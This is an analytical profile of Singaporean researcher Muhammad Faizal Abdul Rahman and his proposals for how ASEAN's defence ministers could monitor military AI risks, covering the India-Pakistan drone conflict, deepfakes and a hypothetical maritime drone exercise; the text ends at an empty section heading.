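# Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman on military AI in Southeast Asia

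## Who he is and how ASEAN handles defence

Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman is a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. His institute shortens his name to Faizal ("Bin Abdul Rahman" means "son of Abdul Rahman"). He writes about regional security, cyber threats and defence technology, and in 2025 he published two short papers on artificial intelligence and the armed forces of Southeast Asia. Military AI includes software that sorts surveillance data or suggests options to a commander, drones that steer themselves, fake video that misleads an enemy's public, and autonomous weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. Faizal thinks the adoption of AI in defence cannot be stopped. He wants the Association of Southeast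 Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has eleven member states, to watch the risks through the defence meetings it already holds.

According to RSIS, he served for many years in Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, which is responsible for the police and internal security, and in the National Security Coordination Secretariat. There he headed teams in intelligence analysis, international relations and national security analysis. He completed the police force's command and staff course in 2009, and at the Ministry of Communications and Information he worked on the overlap between digital security and geopolitics. His degrees are in business administration and strategic studies. The papers reflect his background as an analyst rather than an engineer, since they deal with what states may do to one another with a technology and seldom with how it works. He now belongs to the Regional Security Architecture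 Programme of RSIS's defence institute. "Architecture" is the field's term for the meetings and agreements through which states manage their security together.

He first wrote about AI in the context of policing. He published a commentary called "Robocops" in October 2016 and another in June 2017 on why AI would not displace police analysts. He spent most of the following years on fake news, foreign interference and cyber threats, which led him to defence technology.

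### A small record on military AI

RSIS lists more than a hundred publications by Faizal, but only two deal directly with AI in defence. *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence* (9 May 2025) treats AI as one of several new technologies that might help hold ASEAN together. *AI in Defence* (29 August 2025) covers the risks that ASEAN should monitor and the uses that its militaries could try out together. Both papers are a few pages long and draw on news reports, official documents and other people's research, with no data of his own.

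An earlier article shows where the interest came from. Ahead of the 2023 Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly gathering of defence ministers and officials in Singapore, he wrote The Diplomat's *At SLD 2023, ASEAN Defense Officials Must Tackle Tech Issues* (2023). His complaint there was about a category. ASEAN had filed cyber issues under "non-traditional security", the heading it also uses for piracy, disease and disasters, and had kept "traditional security" for rivalry between major powers and disputes over territory. Faizal argued that technology no longer fits in the first box, and he gave defence officials three matters to think about:

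- New tools may change strategy and the norms of war. They could let militaries fight for longer, for instance, and so produce drawn-out conflicts.
- Private companies such as Microsoft, SpaceX and Palantir had become stakeholders in the war in Ukraine, and their interests might diverge from those of a small state with a small market.
- Small new partnerships such as AUKUS, between Australia, Britain and the United States, could either complement or undercut the older regional forums.

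AI is a minor topic in the article. It appears in lists with quantum computing and hypersonic weapons, and once more in connection with a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon.

His other relevant work consists of comments to the press and papers on the related subjects of digital defence cooperation (July 2023), deepfakes (July 2024), AI-powered influence operations (September 2024) and cyber defence (June 2026). His 2026 opinion pieces have dealt with the major powers' pressure on the region and with the war against Iran. None of his titles after August 2025 is about military AI, so his stated views on it are more than a year old, and the field changes quickly.

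Both 2025 papers carry a notice that the author's views are his own and do not represent the official position of his institute. His views are not Singapore's policy either, though he does have contact with defence officials. In July 2023 RSIS (2023) held a symposium on digital defence with the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence, an official body of ASEAN's defence ministers and one that he wants put to better use. He has also spoken at events run by the Chinese military's academy and on a panel of a NATO-affiliated centre. His readers are largely the officials who attend such meetings, which helps explain why he proposes steps that those officials could take next year.

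### Consensus and the defence ministers

ASEAN is not a military alliance. Its members are not obliged to help one another in war, and they have no joint command. ASEAN's *2026 Cebu Protocol to Amend the Charter* (2026) lists eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. Timor-Leste joined in October 2025.

ASEAN decides by consensus. Members talk until nobody objects, so a single government can hold up the rest. Agreement can still come quickly. Thai PBS World's *ASEAN is more united and flexible* reports that some foreign ministers were still wavering over Timor-Leste's admission less than eighteen hours before the summit of May 2025, and that the leaders agreed to it the next morning. But admitting a small neighbour requires the other members to give up little. A rule on weapons would affect each member's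 plans for its own defence, so the most reluctant government would have far more reason to hold out.

The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM), ASEAN's highest defence forum, first met in Kuala Lumpur in May 2006. Ao (2025) explains in *The 12th ADMM-Plus Meeting* that it aims to build trust through dialogue, openness and a better understanding of shared threats. Faizal describes ASEAN's way of working as "process-based", meaning that it proceeds through meetings, dialogues and consultations. In the defence sector, these include workshops, seminars and tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis.

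The ADMM-Plus brings in eight partners: Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. It first met in Hanoi in October 2010. It has met every year since 2017, according to ISIS Malaysia's *ASEAN ADMM and Regional Defence Cooperation* (2023). Few other forums regularly bring the American and Chinese militaries together with Southeast Asian ones.

Most of its practical work happens in seven Experts' Working Groups, standing bodies that each run exercises and exchanges on one subject. Five date from the start: maritime security, counter-terrorism, disaster relief, peacekeeping and military medicine. The ministers added groups on clearing mines in 2013 and on cybersecurity in 2016. No group covers AI. Angeles (2026), in *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus*, reported that the Philippines and Japan have lately chaired the maritime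 group together, and that Philippine Defence Secretary Gilberto Teodoro Jr cited a joint activity and a programme for future leaders at Subic in September 2026 as examples of what the forum can do.

Ao's judgement of these bodies is mixed, which matters for Faizal's plan to route AI through them. Ao finds that the ADMM-Plus has made steady progress on subjects where agreement comes easily, such as disaster relief and counter-terrorism, but no substantive progress on preventing and resolving conflicts. Ao attributes this to institutional weakness, with the South China Sea disputes and a lack of political trust hindering deeper cooperation. AI could fall into either category. Members would probably find it easier to agree on an exercise that uses software to track fishing boats than on a talk about which armed drones each navy keeps near a disputed reef.

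Attendance is another weak point, because a forum for building trust with China is much less useful in a year when China's minister doesn't attend. China sent its defence attaché in Manila to the ADMM-Plus in Cebu in October 2026. Angeles cites Chinese state media as calling him the lowest-ranking representative Beijing had ever sent. Ariffin (2026) reported in *Philippines rejects China's claim that it imposed 'obstacles' to ASEAN defence meeting* that Beijing accused the Philippine hosts of putting obstacles in its way, and that Manila denied it.

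The chair also changes hands every year. Malaysia held it in 2025 and the Philippines in 2026, and Singapore takes it for 2027. The chair hosts the meetings and has a large say in the agenda, so a subject that matters to one host can get less attention under the next. In Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions* (2025), Faizal called a one-year term too short for significant progress on AI in defence and suggested that Malaysia work with the Philippines to keep the subject under discussion.

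In October 2026 US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a new framework for defence cooperation between ASEAN and the United States, which Singapore has agreed to facilitate. Cepeda (2026), in *Singapore to steer ‘mutually beneficial’ US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities*, reported that Washington had yet to give details and that analysts expected the framework to cover maritime security, training and capacity-building. Thailand welcomed the idea on condition that it complement ASEAN's own mechanisms and not sharpen the rivalry between the powers. Negotiating the framework may leave Singapore little time for AI as chair in 2027, unless AI is included in the training and capacity-building.

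### The joint statement of February 2025

The defence ministers adopted a joint statement on cooperation on AI in the defence sector on 26 February 2025, at a retreat in Penang (a less formal session of the ADMM). Both of Faizal's 2025 papers start from it. ASEAN then had ten members. Singh notes in *“United Response” To China!* that Timor-Leste took part as an observer and that Myanmar was represented by a non-political delegate instead of a minister, in line with ASEAN practice.

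The ASEAN (2025) text is three pages long, with thirteen numbered points of preamble followed by four commitments. In the preamble, the ministers expect AI to bring benefits such as greater precision and accuracy, and they name four dangers: an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict. They also state that their own defence establishments are already building AI into military applications, which supports Faizal's premise that adoption will go ahead regardless.

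The first commitment is to promote the "accountable and responsible use of AI in the defence sector", in line with international law, including the law of armed conflict. It includes the document's firmest statement, that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines".

Under the second, the ministers promise to promote cooperation that raises the technological level of ASEAN's militaries and narrows the gaps between them. The means they list are exchanges of best practice, technical assistance, training, joint research and transfers of technology "on mutually agreed terms". This may be the most attractive part of the text for the poorer members, but it is also the part that would spread military AI further.

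The other two commitments rely on existing bodies. The ministers undertake to build collective knowledge of AI, including under the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence and the Experts' Working Group on cybersecurity. All three are cyber bodies, so the expertise would build up among people who defend networks rather than those who buy drones or plan patrols. The fourth commitment encourages all the Experts' Working Groups to bring AI into their work "where appropriate".

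The ministers could hardly have used a stronger verb than "encourage", because the working groups belong to the ADMM-Plus, which also includes the eight partners. Only the ASEAN ministers adopted this statement, and partners such as China, Russia and the United States have not agreed to anything in it.

The ministers define neither AI nor responsible use. Their three-page text never uses the word "weapon", so it does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon or limit where or against whom a state may use one. The ministers set no deadline or review date and make no provision for enforcement. They do not ask members to report on what they have done or to tell their neighbours what systems they field. The preamble takes note of two United Nations texts but mentions neither REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI, nor the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 on the same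 subject.

The ministers mention human control over force only in the tenth point of the preamble, where they recognise a need for safeguards, including some on "human judgement and control over the use of force". They do not say what these safeguards are, and none of the four commitments addresses them. The line about machines and accountability covers who must answer for an attack, but not how much a machine may decide on its own. On a plain reading, a commander could deploy a weapon that picks its own targets and still comply with the statement, provided that the commander remained accountable and the attack was lawful.

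The need for consensus probably explains much of this thinness, since ten governments with very different armed forces and relations with China and the United States had to accept every line. The text is best read as permission. Officials who want to put AI into next year's maritime exercise can cite its endorsement by every ASEAN defence ministry, but the phrase "where appropriate" also allows them to leave the subject alone.

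Progress therefore depends on whoever takes the matter up next. At their twentieth regular meeting, in Cebu in October 2026, the ministers adopted two documents, neither of which has AI in its title. One marks fifty years of ASEAN's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, and the other marks twenty years of the ADMM.

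## What he thinks AI changes for the region's militaries

Faizal wants ASEAN's defence meetings to take up AI because of how he expects it to change armed forces. He explains most of his reasoning in his August 2025 paper, *AI in Defence*, where he calls adoption "an unstoppable trend" and compares it with the arrival of aircraft in the early 1900s. Aircraft changed the character of war and also gave militaries a way to deliver disaster relief. He expects AI to have similar peaceful uses as well as combat uses.

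The comparison makes it plausible that every armed force in the region will want some AI. It is less useful for predicting which uses each will adopt, since an air force can fly relief missions without ever buying a bomber. Most of Faizal's concerns depend on which uses they choose.

### Organisation, operations and strategy

Faizal sorts the effects into three dimensions. One is organisational behaviour, or how a military thinks and prepares, for which AI supplies "smarter tools to augment human judgement and effort". His examples come from the major powers. US Cyber Command has asked for money to develop its AI roadmap, a plan for keeping its lead in cyber operations, and China's military uses the language model DeepSeek for non-combat work and for simulating battles. These examples show that the two militaries are acquiring AI, but not yet that it has changed how either behaves.

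His example for operations is the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF), which announced in August 2025 that new soldiers would learn to operate drones, a lesson taken from the war in Ukraine. His colleague Michael Raska writes in RSIS's *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (2025) that from July 2025 every recruit learns both to fly drones and to counter them. Raska thinks the training is valuable but not transformative by itself, because Ukraine's best drone units succeed by changing their tactics and software from day to day.

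The example is weak evidence about AI, because a recruit who steers a small drone by hand is flying a remote-controlled aircraft. Singapore's defence minister made a similar point to parliament in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing* (2026), saying that "remotely piloted platforms" would be a better name for unmanned systems, since they still need people. Faizal adds that Russia and Ukraine are competing to field AI-powered drones. But the headline judgement of the analysis he links to for this, by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, is that the AI revolution on the battlefield had not yet arrived.

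At the strategic level, he argues that advanced countries gain influence by exporting military AI and shaping the standards for its use, which creates "spheres of influence where geopolitics and technology intersect". He doesn't explain how this happens or give an example, but one possible mechanism is that a buyer relies on its supplier for updates and training, and its next purchase has to work with the last. Zaqy (2026) described a similar danger in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Zaqy Mohamad*, saying that export controls are splitting technology into blocs where access depends on political alignment. In the same speech he welcomed a partnership with Anduril, an American defence company, on software that lets unmanned aircraft coordinate with one another, which suggests that a small state may have to rely on foreign suppliers even when it sees the danger.

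Faizal also expects AI to affect deterrence. More precise and lethal weapons may weaken soldiers' will to fight and change how an adversary weighs the risks of attacking.

### The India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025

His main example is the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan, which he calls instructive on the risks of AI. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) reconstructs the events. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck nine sites with cruise missiles and other weapons. Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft that day, and from 8 to 10 May it sent waves of drones that India's air defences largely defeated. A ceasefire followed on 10 May. Clary puts the death toll at fewer than 200.

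Clary's review supports the facts that Faizal relies on. For the first time, both countries used drones to do damage to each other. There is no evidence that manned aircraft from either side entered the other's airspace, and disinformation was exceptionally heavy. Faizal's inferences from these facts are more open to dispute.

Faizal thinks deepfakes, which are convincing video or audio made with AI, could cause a miscalculation that leads to military escalation or even a nuclear crisis. A fabricated clip could show an air base in flames, for example. If the public believed it and demanded a response, or officers without better information treated it as an attack, the government might retaliate for something that never happened. He adds that fakes keep circulating after fighting ends, which makes relations harder to repair.

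Some evidence supports the claim that false beliefs can lead to escalation. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026) concludes that perceptions, more than objective conditions, drove the escalation. Joshua White, a former US official, writes in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025) that Indian media spread false rumours, such as the destruction of Karachi's port and the house arrest of Pakistan's army chief. White thinks such stories risked pushing leaders to act more assertively. But he warns against exaggerating the effect of misinformation on the conduct of operations, and neither of those rumours required AI. Faizal reports that deepfakes did circulate, but he does not identify a military decision that any of them changed.

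His argument about drones is more developed. Both sides used swarms and loitering munitions, which wait over an area and then dive onto a target, to overwhelm air defences and strike across the border. Faizal grants that these systems "may offer a restrained form of warfare", but he worries about what happens if governments get used to them. Because a strike costs little and puts no pilot in danger, leaders may approve attacks they would once have refused. Small strikes then become routine until one does more damage than intended, or looks like the start of something bigger, and the other side hits back hard. He also thinks mutual suspicion has already drawn the two countries into an AI arms race.

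His reasoning closely follows an article he links to, Basrur's *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities* (2025), which warned that frequent low-level strikes could escalate. Yet Basrur judged the role of drones in this conflict "limited and symbolic" and said they were generally the least escalatory step available. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* takes the same view and notes that both countries used drones to probe each other's defences.

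White suggests that drones could be fairly safe to use in a future crisis, since neither military reacted with extreme alarm when, according to officials on both sides, hundreds flew over four nights. But he worries that a drone that disables an important radar might bring disproportionate retaliation, because an attack on air defences can look like preparation for a larger raid. According to Basrur, Indian drones did destroy a Pakistani air defence radar during the fighting, and the two governments still agreed to a ceasefire within days. One lucky outcome doesn't make such strikes safe, especially as White doubts both governments' claims that they were carefully managing the risks. Clary credits them with some ability to control escalation, though each at times surprised the other.

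Faizal is right to worry if drone strikes are extra attacks that would not otherwise have happened, but drones make a conflict milder if they replace missiles or bombing raids. The events of May 2025 give his worry only limited support. India opened with cruise missiles and hit targets deeper in Pakistani Punjab than at any time since 1971, so cheap drones did not lead it to use force. According to Clary, both sides kept manned aircraft out of enemy airspace because they feared air defences, so some of the drones may have replaced planes.

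Later evidence seems to fit Faizal's view better. Clary describes earlier drone use along the Line of Control, the military boundary in Kashmir, as sporadic and gives smuggling as an example. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare*, both countries now use drones there constantly, for spying and attacks. Humayun (2026), in *Looking Ahead*, found that drones used in the May 2025 conflict killed or injured civilians and sharply raised the sense of threat among both populations. An angry public can push a government towards a response that its generals think unnecessary. Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn* (2026) concluded that the May 2025 conflict may have lowered the threshold for the next one, although that conclusion concerned the whole conflict, not just drones.

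Faizal's case is good evidence about rumours and cheap unmanned weapons, but weaker evidence about AI. White explains the dangers of the drone war without mentioning AI, and those dangers would be much the same if a person had steered every drone. The case would be stronger evidence about AI if the drones had chosen their own targets, or if one operator had directed a swarm too large to supervise.

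### Propaganda and drones in the South China Sea

Faizal had applied both concerns to his own region a few months earlier. In May 2025 he told Free Malaysia Today that tensions in the South China Sea, particularly between China and the Philippines, had already led to AI-driven propaganda. He described it as cognitive warfare, which means seeking strategic gain by shaping how people in another state think and make decisions. He said countries with claims in the sea need to prepare for it. The article doesn't identify any particular campaign.

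His fullest treatment of the subject is *Enhancing ASEAN Cooperation Against AI-Powered Cyber Influence Operations* (Ang and Faizal, 2024), a commentary written with Benjamin Ang, who heads the national security centre at RSIS. They compare text and video generators to commercial drones. Cheap drones gave weaker forces some airpower, and cheap generators give them some of the power over information that only major cyber powers used to have. Their main example is an operation, probably Iranian, that used ChatGPT to write divisive articles about the 2024 US presidential campaign. Hackers linked to North Korea also used AI tools to identify experts and organisations working on defence in the Asia-Pacific.

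They also argue that people who know deepfakes exist may dismiss genuine material as fake. In a crisis, this could be as dangerous as a successful forgery, because a government's truthful denial of an attack would be harder to believe.

Their explanation of why ASEAN should care about an American election is less convincing. They argue that such operations could deepen divisions in the United States, which might change its defence strategy, lead other major powers to adjust their forces and so affect Southeast Asia. Each step is possible, but they give no evidence that the Iranian articles reached many readers, let alone changed policy. Their stronger reason is that the same methods could be used against Southeast Asia, since people in one country can produce persuasive falsehoods and send them anywhere.

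His remarks on drones to Free Malaysia Today were more favourable. The newspaper reported that Indonesia was developing drones with Türkiye and that Viettel, the Vietnamese military's technology arm, was building AI into radar and electronic warfare systems. Faizal said that AI-enabled drones could support Indonesia's defences near the Natuna Islands and that Vietnam could use such systems on the islets it controls. He treated them as ordinary means for a smaller state to watch and defend contested waters. The risk he drew from the example of India and Pakistan three months later also applies in those waters, since a drone that one state uses for its own security may alarm the crew of the ship it is following.

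### Three risks to monitor

Faizal concludes from this analysis that ASEAN should watch three risks. The first is a loss of human control over AI, in cyberspace or in the physical world, that causes misperception and damages relations between states. His concern here is diplomatic, whereas debates about autonomous weapons usually centre on whether a machine may lawfully or morally decide to kill. If a software fault sent an unmanned patrol boat across a maritime border, the neighbouring navy might well assume that somebody had ordered it there.

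He also thinks guardrails may fall behind the technology. He wants them to keep military AI within international law and the principles of the ASEAN Charter, which include respect for sovereignty and non-interference. The Charter's principles would also cover conduct that breaks no law of war, such as using AI to inflame a neighbour's domestic politics, although he doesn't develop the idea.

The remaining risk is an attack on the data and digital infrastructure that AI depends on. He treats it briefly, though he later proposes that military cyber units discuss it with their civilian counterparts. This risk has probably grown the most since he wrote. Leong (2026), in *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*, warned that one person with access to the latest models can now do in minutes what used to take a team months. Leong cited reports that Anthropic's Mythos model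 had found vulnerabilities in classified systems within hours. An intruder has more to gain when a military feeds its sensor data into AI, because tampering with that data can change what commanders believe they are seeing.

### Decision support

Faizal says very little about decision support, software that analyses data or suggests options while a person makes the decision. Beyond the line about tools that augment human judgement, he says only that AI can support planners and commanders and that an exercise might use it to predict a vessel's intent. He doesn't discuss what happens when the software is wrong, or when it is right but leaves people too little time to think.

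Phua (2026), in *AI and Military Decision-Making*, an RSIS commentary published ten months after Faizal's paper, argues that AI can flag unusual activity and propose responses in seconds, but working out what an adversary intends remains slow. Phua starts from the Chinese exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, which other governments could detect at once but could not tell with confidence whether they were a political signal, coercion or preparation for war.

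The danger arises because leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion. They may send ships or consult allies just in case. The other side sees the ships, takes them for preparation to attack and responds, and the first government now has to interpret a situation that it has helped to create. Phua therefore suggests four questions before anyone acts on an AI-enabled warning:

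- Is the response visible to others?
- Can it be reversed if later information changes the assessment?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it narrow future options before leaders understand what is happening?

Faizal's list omits a risk that Phua describes. Faizal traces misperception to a loss of human control, but in Phua's account the crisis gets worse even though the machine works properly and people make every decision. Keeping a human in charge would not be enough to prevent this. Phua has no example of AI causing such a crisis, and says the false alarms he cites from 1983 and 1995 do not show that AI will cause one. Those episodes do illustrate the value of having time to reassess a warning.

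### Singapore's forces since the paper

The gap matters more now because Singapore is introducing AI to support commanders' decisions, the part of military work that Faizal covers least. Some of its plans were public before he wrote. GovInsider's *Singapore’s defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity*, on a summit held in March 2025, reported that the defence ministry would develop generative AI for this purpose.

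Drones have become ordinary equipment. In February 2026, Chan told parliament that unmanned vessels were already patrolling the Singapore Strait alongside crewed ones, and that the SAF would combine expensive conventional systems with cheap commercial technology. In November, Wong (2026) reported in *No change in number of NSFs in leadership roles* that each rifle company in the army's new type of infantry battalion will carry four types of drones.

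The larger change is in targeting. At a demonstration in April, one operator directed several surveillance drones, and AI identified targets in their footage for rocket artillery and Apache helicopters. Two Apaches then carried out a simulated strike (Jong, *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong observes SAF’s sense-strike integrated capabilities*, 2026). Jong does not report who checks a target before the helicopters fire, or how long that person has to do it. In November the SAF also opened a training command for its digital and intelligence service, where soldiers will learn to use AI to analyse large amounts of data and help the military make decisions (Lianhe Zaobao, *国防数码防卫与情报军新设训练指挥部 教军人用AI提取情报*, 2026).

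Chan said in June that AI can help militaries identify targets and choose weapons faster, but that humans must remain part of every military operation, the Singapore newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026) reported. He warned against handing responsibility to an algorithm that nobody understands. Faizal describes AI as a tool. Leong went further, telling defence officials in July that technology was increasingly becoming "an actor in its own right".

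How much human involvement achieves will depend partly on the time available. Zaqy says modern forces have only seconds to detect a threat, decide and act. A commander who approves a strike in those seconds would meet Chan's condition but have no time for Phua's questions. Phua grants that delay may carry unacceptable risks in some crises, and an incoming swarm of drones could well be one. Such a quick approval would be much harder to justify in a peacetime standoff at sea, where the other ship may only be sending a signal.

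## What he proposes ASEAN should do

Faizal's proposals start from the rivalry between China and the United States. In The Diplomat in 2023, he wrote that the two powers' reactions to each other had made a conflict between them "more likely than ever", and that they were competing over technology, among other things. Southeast Asian governments can do little to stop this. He wanted their defence officials to work out what it would mean for small states, beginning with strategy and norms, private technology firms, and small-group partnerships.

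### Small states and rival powers

He worried about drawn-out wars. He also thought that states might use a war to test their technology, and that cyber operations might continue while the two sides negotiated. A neighbour's networks could then come under attack after the shooting had stopped.

He worried that a military could come to depend on private firms. A government that backs up vital data in a foreign data centre needs to stay on good terms with both the company and the country that hosts it. He was also unsure that technology firms would support a state with a different political system as they had supported Ukraine.

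His main example of a partnership was Pillar II of AUKUS, which covers undersea drones, AI, hypersonic weapons and other advanced technology. A small state may want access to such technology, but a major power could see that state's participation as a threat. Faizal called this a conundrum and did not resolve it. In *Role of ADMM/ADMM-Plus* (2024) he attributed the growth of such partnerships partly to dissatisfaction among ASEAN's partners with its "over-emphasis on norms and processes". He still thought it more practical for ASEAN to adapt its existing bodies than to create new ones, and his AI proposals follow that preference.

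He returned to the position of small states in *Preserving ASEAN's Strategic Autonomy Amid Pressures in the Strategic Landscape*, an article published on 30 November 2026 by RSDI, a security institute in Abu Dhabi. He defines strategic autonomy as a state's ability to pursue its own interests in security, economics and technology without other powers constraining it. A state need not be self-sufficient to have this autonomy, but it needs credible armed forces, secure supplies of arms and spare parts, and the ability to operate without relying entirely on others for intelligence, logistics or approval. For ASEAN as a group, it can mean the freedom to take its own position when a major power presses it to align.

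Faizal wants ASEAN to define strategic autonomy for itself and then put it into practice by cooperating in areas where its members share the same dependencies. His examples are the digital domain and outer space, since every member's military and economy relies on networks and satellites. He does not mention military AI when he defines strategic autonomy or explains why he chose these two areas. His definition would easily cover it, because an armed force that uses a foreign company's model to analyse intelligence depends on that company, but this is an inference from what he wrote.

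ASEAN's current work in both areas is mainly civilian. His first digital example is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which could harmonise members' rules on trade, data and cybersecurity. ASEAN's leaders also adopted their first declaration on space cooperation that same month. Newsbytes.PH's *Asean adopts first space cooperation declaration* (2026) lists its priorities as safety, commercial development and workforce training.

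### Would usefulness keep ASEAN united?

ASEAN's members have to agree with each other before ASEAN can take its own positions. In his May 2025 paper, *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence*, Faizal warns that competition between the major powers is pulling the members apart, and he offers technology as part of the remedy. He argues that if ASEAN's defence bodies use new technology well, they will be more useful to the members, which will keep the bodies relevant and give the members "a practical reason" to stay united.

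The uses he suggests are modest. Officers could keep in touch between meetings through digital platforms for cultural exchange. Officials could have language models write harder crisis scenarios for tabletop exercises, and a chatbot could help visitors navigate the ADMM website. After a disaster, militaries could use drones to search for survivors and deliver supplies, and 3D printers to make critical items on site. He also suggests a regional platform for sharing information about damage to undersea cables and pipelines.

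Most of this would be cheap and worth having, but it would be unlikely to hold the members together when their interests diverge. A defence ministry can buy a language model or a rescue drone by itself, and would keep the benefit even if it fell out with its neighbours. The chatbot would make ASEAN's process more convenient, but it would not address the complaint Faizal reported in October 2024, that ASEAN's partners wanted results.

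The cable platform is a better idea, because its value depends on other countries taking part. A cable that serves several countries can break in the waters of any one of them, and a government that withdrew from the platform would lose its neighbours' reports. Drones for disaster relief could work similarly if militaries pooled them and agreed in advance to allow flights into one another's airspace, though Faizal doesn't propose this.

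The fighting between Thailand and Cambodia in July 2025 was a hard test of the argument. Both countries had belonged to the ADMM since it began, and nearly two decades of practical cooperation did not prevent the fighting. In ASEAN's Kuala Lumpur Joint Declaration (2025), issued in October on "ASEAN Unity for Security and Prosperity", the defence ministers welcomed the creation of a team of ASEAN observers to monitor the ceasefire.

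ASEAN was therefore useful after the damage was done, because it could send people to the border. This supports a narrower version of Faizal's argument, that members value ASEAN when it helps them with the dispute that divides them. His August 2025 proposals come closer to offering such help than a chatbot does, since they concern how neighbours interpret one another's forces.

### Monitoring risks through existing bodies

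In *AI in Defence*, Faizal asks ASEAN to monitor the risks of AI through its existing defence bodies, including the three cyber bodies that the ministers named in February. He wants the officials who represent each country there to pass on the bodies' discussions and analysis to the relevant departments of their own ministries. This small step addresses a common failure, in which a report goes no further than the person who attended the meeting.

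These bodies could get only part of the information they need. Since the ministers' February statement doesn't ask members to disclose what they field, monitoring would rely on public sources and whatever governments volunteered. The ministers' cyber centre runs a Telegram channel and a platform for sharing data on malware, and Faizal explains in *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace* (2026) that ASEAN militaries use them to exchange unclassified information. These channels could spread a warning about a deepfake quickly, but a navy would still learn little about the software on its neighbour's patrol boats.

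He also wants defence officials to talk to ASEAN's civilian experts. ASEAN divides its work into political-security, economic and socio-cultural "communities". The defence ministers belong to the first and the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance to the second, so they have no natural occasion to meet. Faizal proposes exchanges between them on the risks and responsible use of AI. In a separate exchange, military cyber units would discuss attacks on AI systems, and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure that militaries need, with the ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team, a civilian body.

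Civilian officials may well be the first to learn how a commercial model fails, and militaries use many of the same models. But ASEAN's guide on AI governance and ethics is meant for public policy and private companies. Defence officials would have to work out for themselves how its principles apply to a decision to use force.

Faizal presented the same ideas in August 2025 at a meeting of the region's defence research institutes in Pattaya, Thailand. NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) lists nine countries as attending, but not Cambodia, which had fought Thailand the month before. Several speakers wanted more than Faizal did. The Indonesian military's research centre called for a permanent working group on AI in defence, and Indonesia's defence university called for a binding code of conduct. A speaker from Malaysia's national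 defence university, like Faizal, preferred to use existing bodies, and wanted to add AI to the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network.

The institutes' joint recommendations to the ministers included exchanges with the civilian AI and cyber bodies and the use of AI in the Experts' Working Groups, both of which resemble Faizal's proposals. But their first recommendation was a code for responsible military AI, which he had not asked for, and this puts him among the more cautious people at the meeting.

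### A maritime exercise

His most concrete proposal is to put AI into the exercises of the Experts' Working Groups. He gives the example of a maritime security exercise in which AI helps to track activity at sea and analyses how vessels behave in order "to predict their intent", while sea drones cover areas too large for crewed ships. Participants would look for the risks as well as the benefits. What they learned could then inform three confidence-building measures:

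- advance notice of drone deployments near maritime borders
- a regional consensus on the minimum level of human oversight
- stress tests of how useful drones are in coordinated sea patrols

Faizal describes each measure in only a phrase, so the following example is invented to show how they might work. None of its details or numbers come from his paper.

Suppose a fishing boat loses all electrical power near an undersea cable, close to the border between two countries' waters. It drifts, and its tracking signal disappears. The first country's software is trained to treat a missing signal and lingering as signs of sabotage, so it rates the boat as a probable threat, and the navy sends a sea drone to investigate. The second country's coastguard sees an unmanned craft approaching one of its fishing boats and sends a patrol ship to protect the crew. To the first navy, the patrol ship looks like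 an escort for a saboteur. Both governments acted defensively, but each now has more reason to suspect the other.

Such mistakes could be common even with good software, because so few vessels are hostile. If 10 vessels in 10,000 were hostile, and the software flagged 90% of those and 2% of the rest, it would raise 9 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so only about 4% of its alerts would be right. An officer who had heard that the system catches 90% of threats might easily assume that 90% of its alerts are genuine.

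With advance notice, the second country's coastguard would know that drones patrol the area and would be less likely to mistake one for the start of an attack. But notice would not correct the prediction, and notice of routine patrols would not explain why a drone had left its route to approach a particular boat. To give notice, a navy would also have to reveal something about where it patrols. Two countries that dispute their border might not agree on which deployments are near it.

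A minimum of human oversight would apply earlier, before the drone set off. The rule might require an officer to check the alert against other information and call the neighbouring coastguard. In this case there is time to do both, and the call could resolve the incident. A rule that only required someone to approve the launch would achieve much less, since the officer might simply trust the alert. Members would have to agree on which decisions need a person and what that person must check. Faizal does not suggest what the minimum should be.

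Stress tests could show both navies how often the software is wrong. Faizal mentions only testing the drones' usefulness, but organisers could add boats with dead transmitters, bad weather and jammed radio links, and count the false alarms. Officers who had watched a system misjudge a harmless boat would have good reason to question the next alert. But navies are unlikely to bring their best software to an exercise that may include China, Russia and the United States, so they might test a commercial product that none of them relies on.

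The two governments would also need a way to talk once their ships were moving. ASEAN's defence ministers have a hotline, the ASEAN Direct Communications Infrastructure, but Faizal wrote in 2024 that its procedures might need streamlining to work quickly in a conflict. A maritime exercise would be a good time to test the hotline.

### What ASEAN's defence bodies have done since

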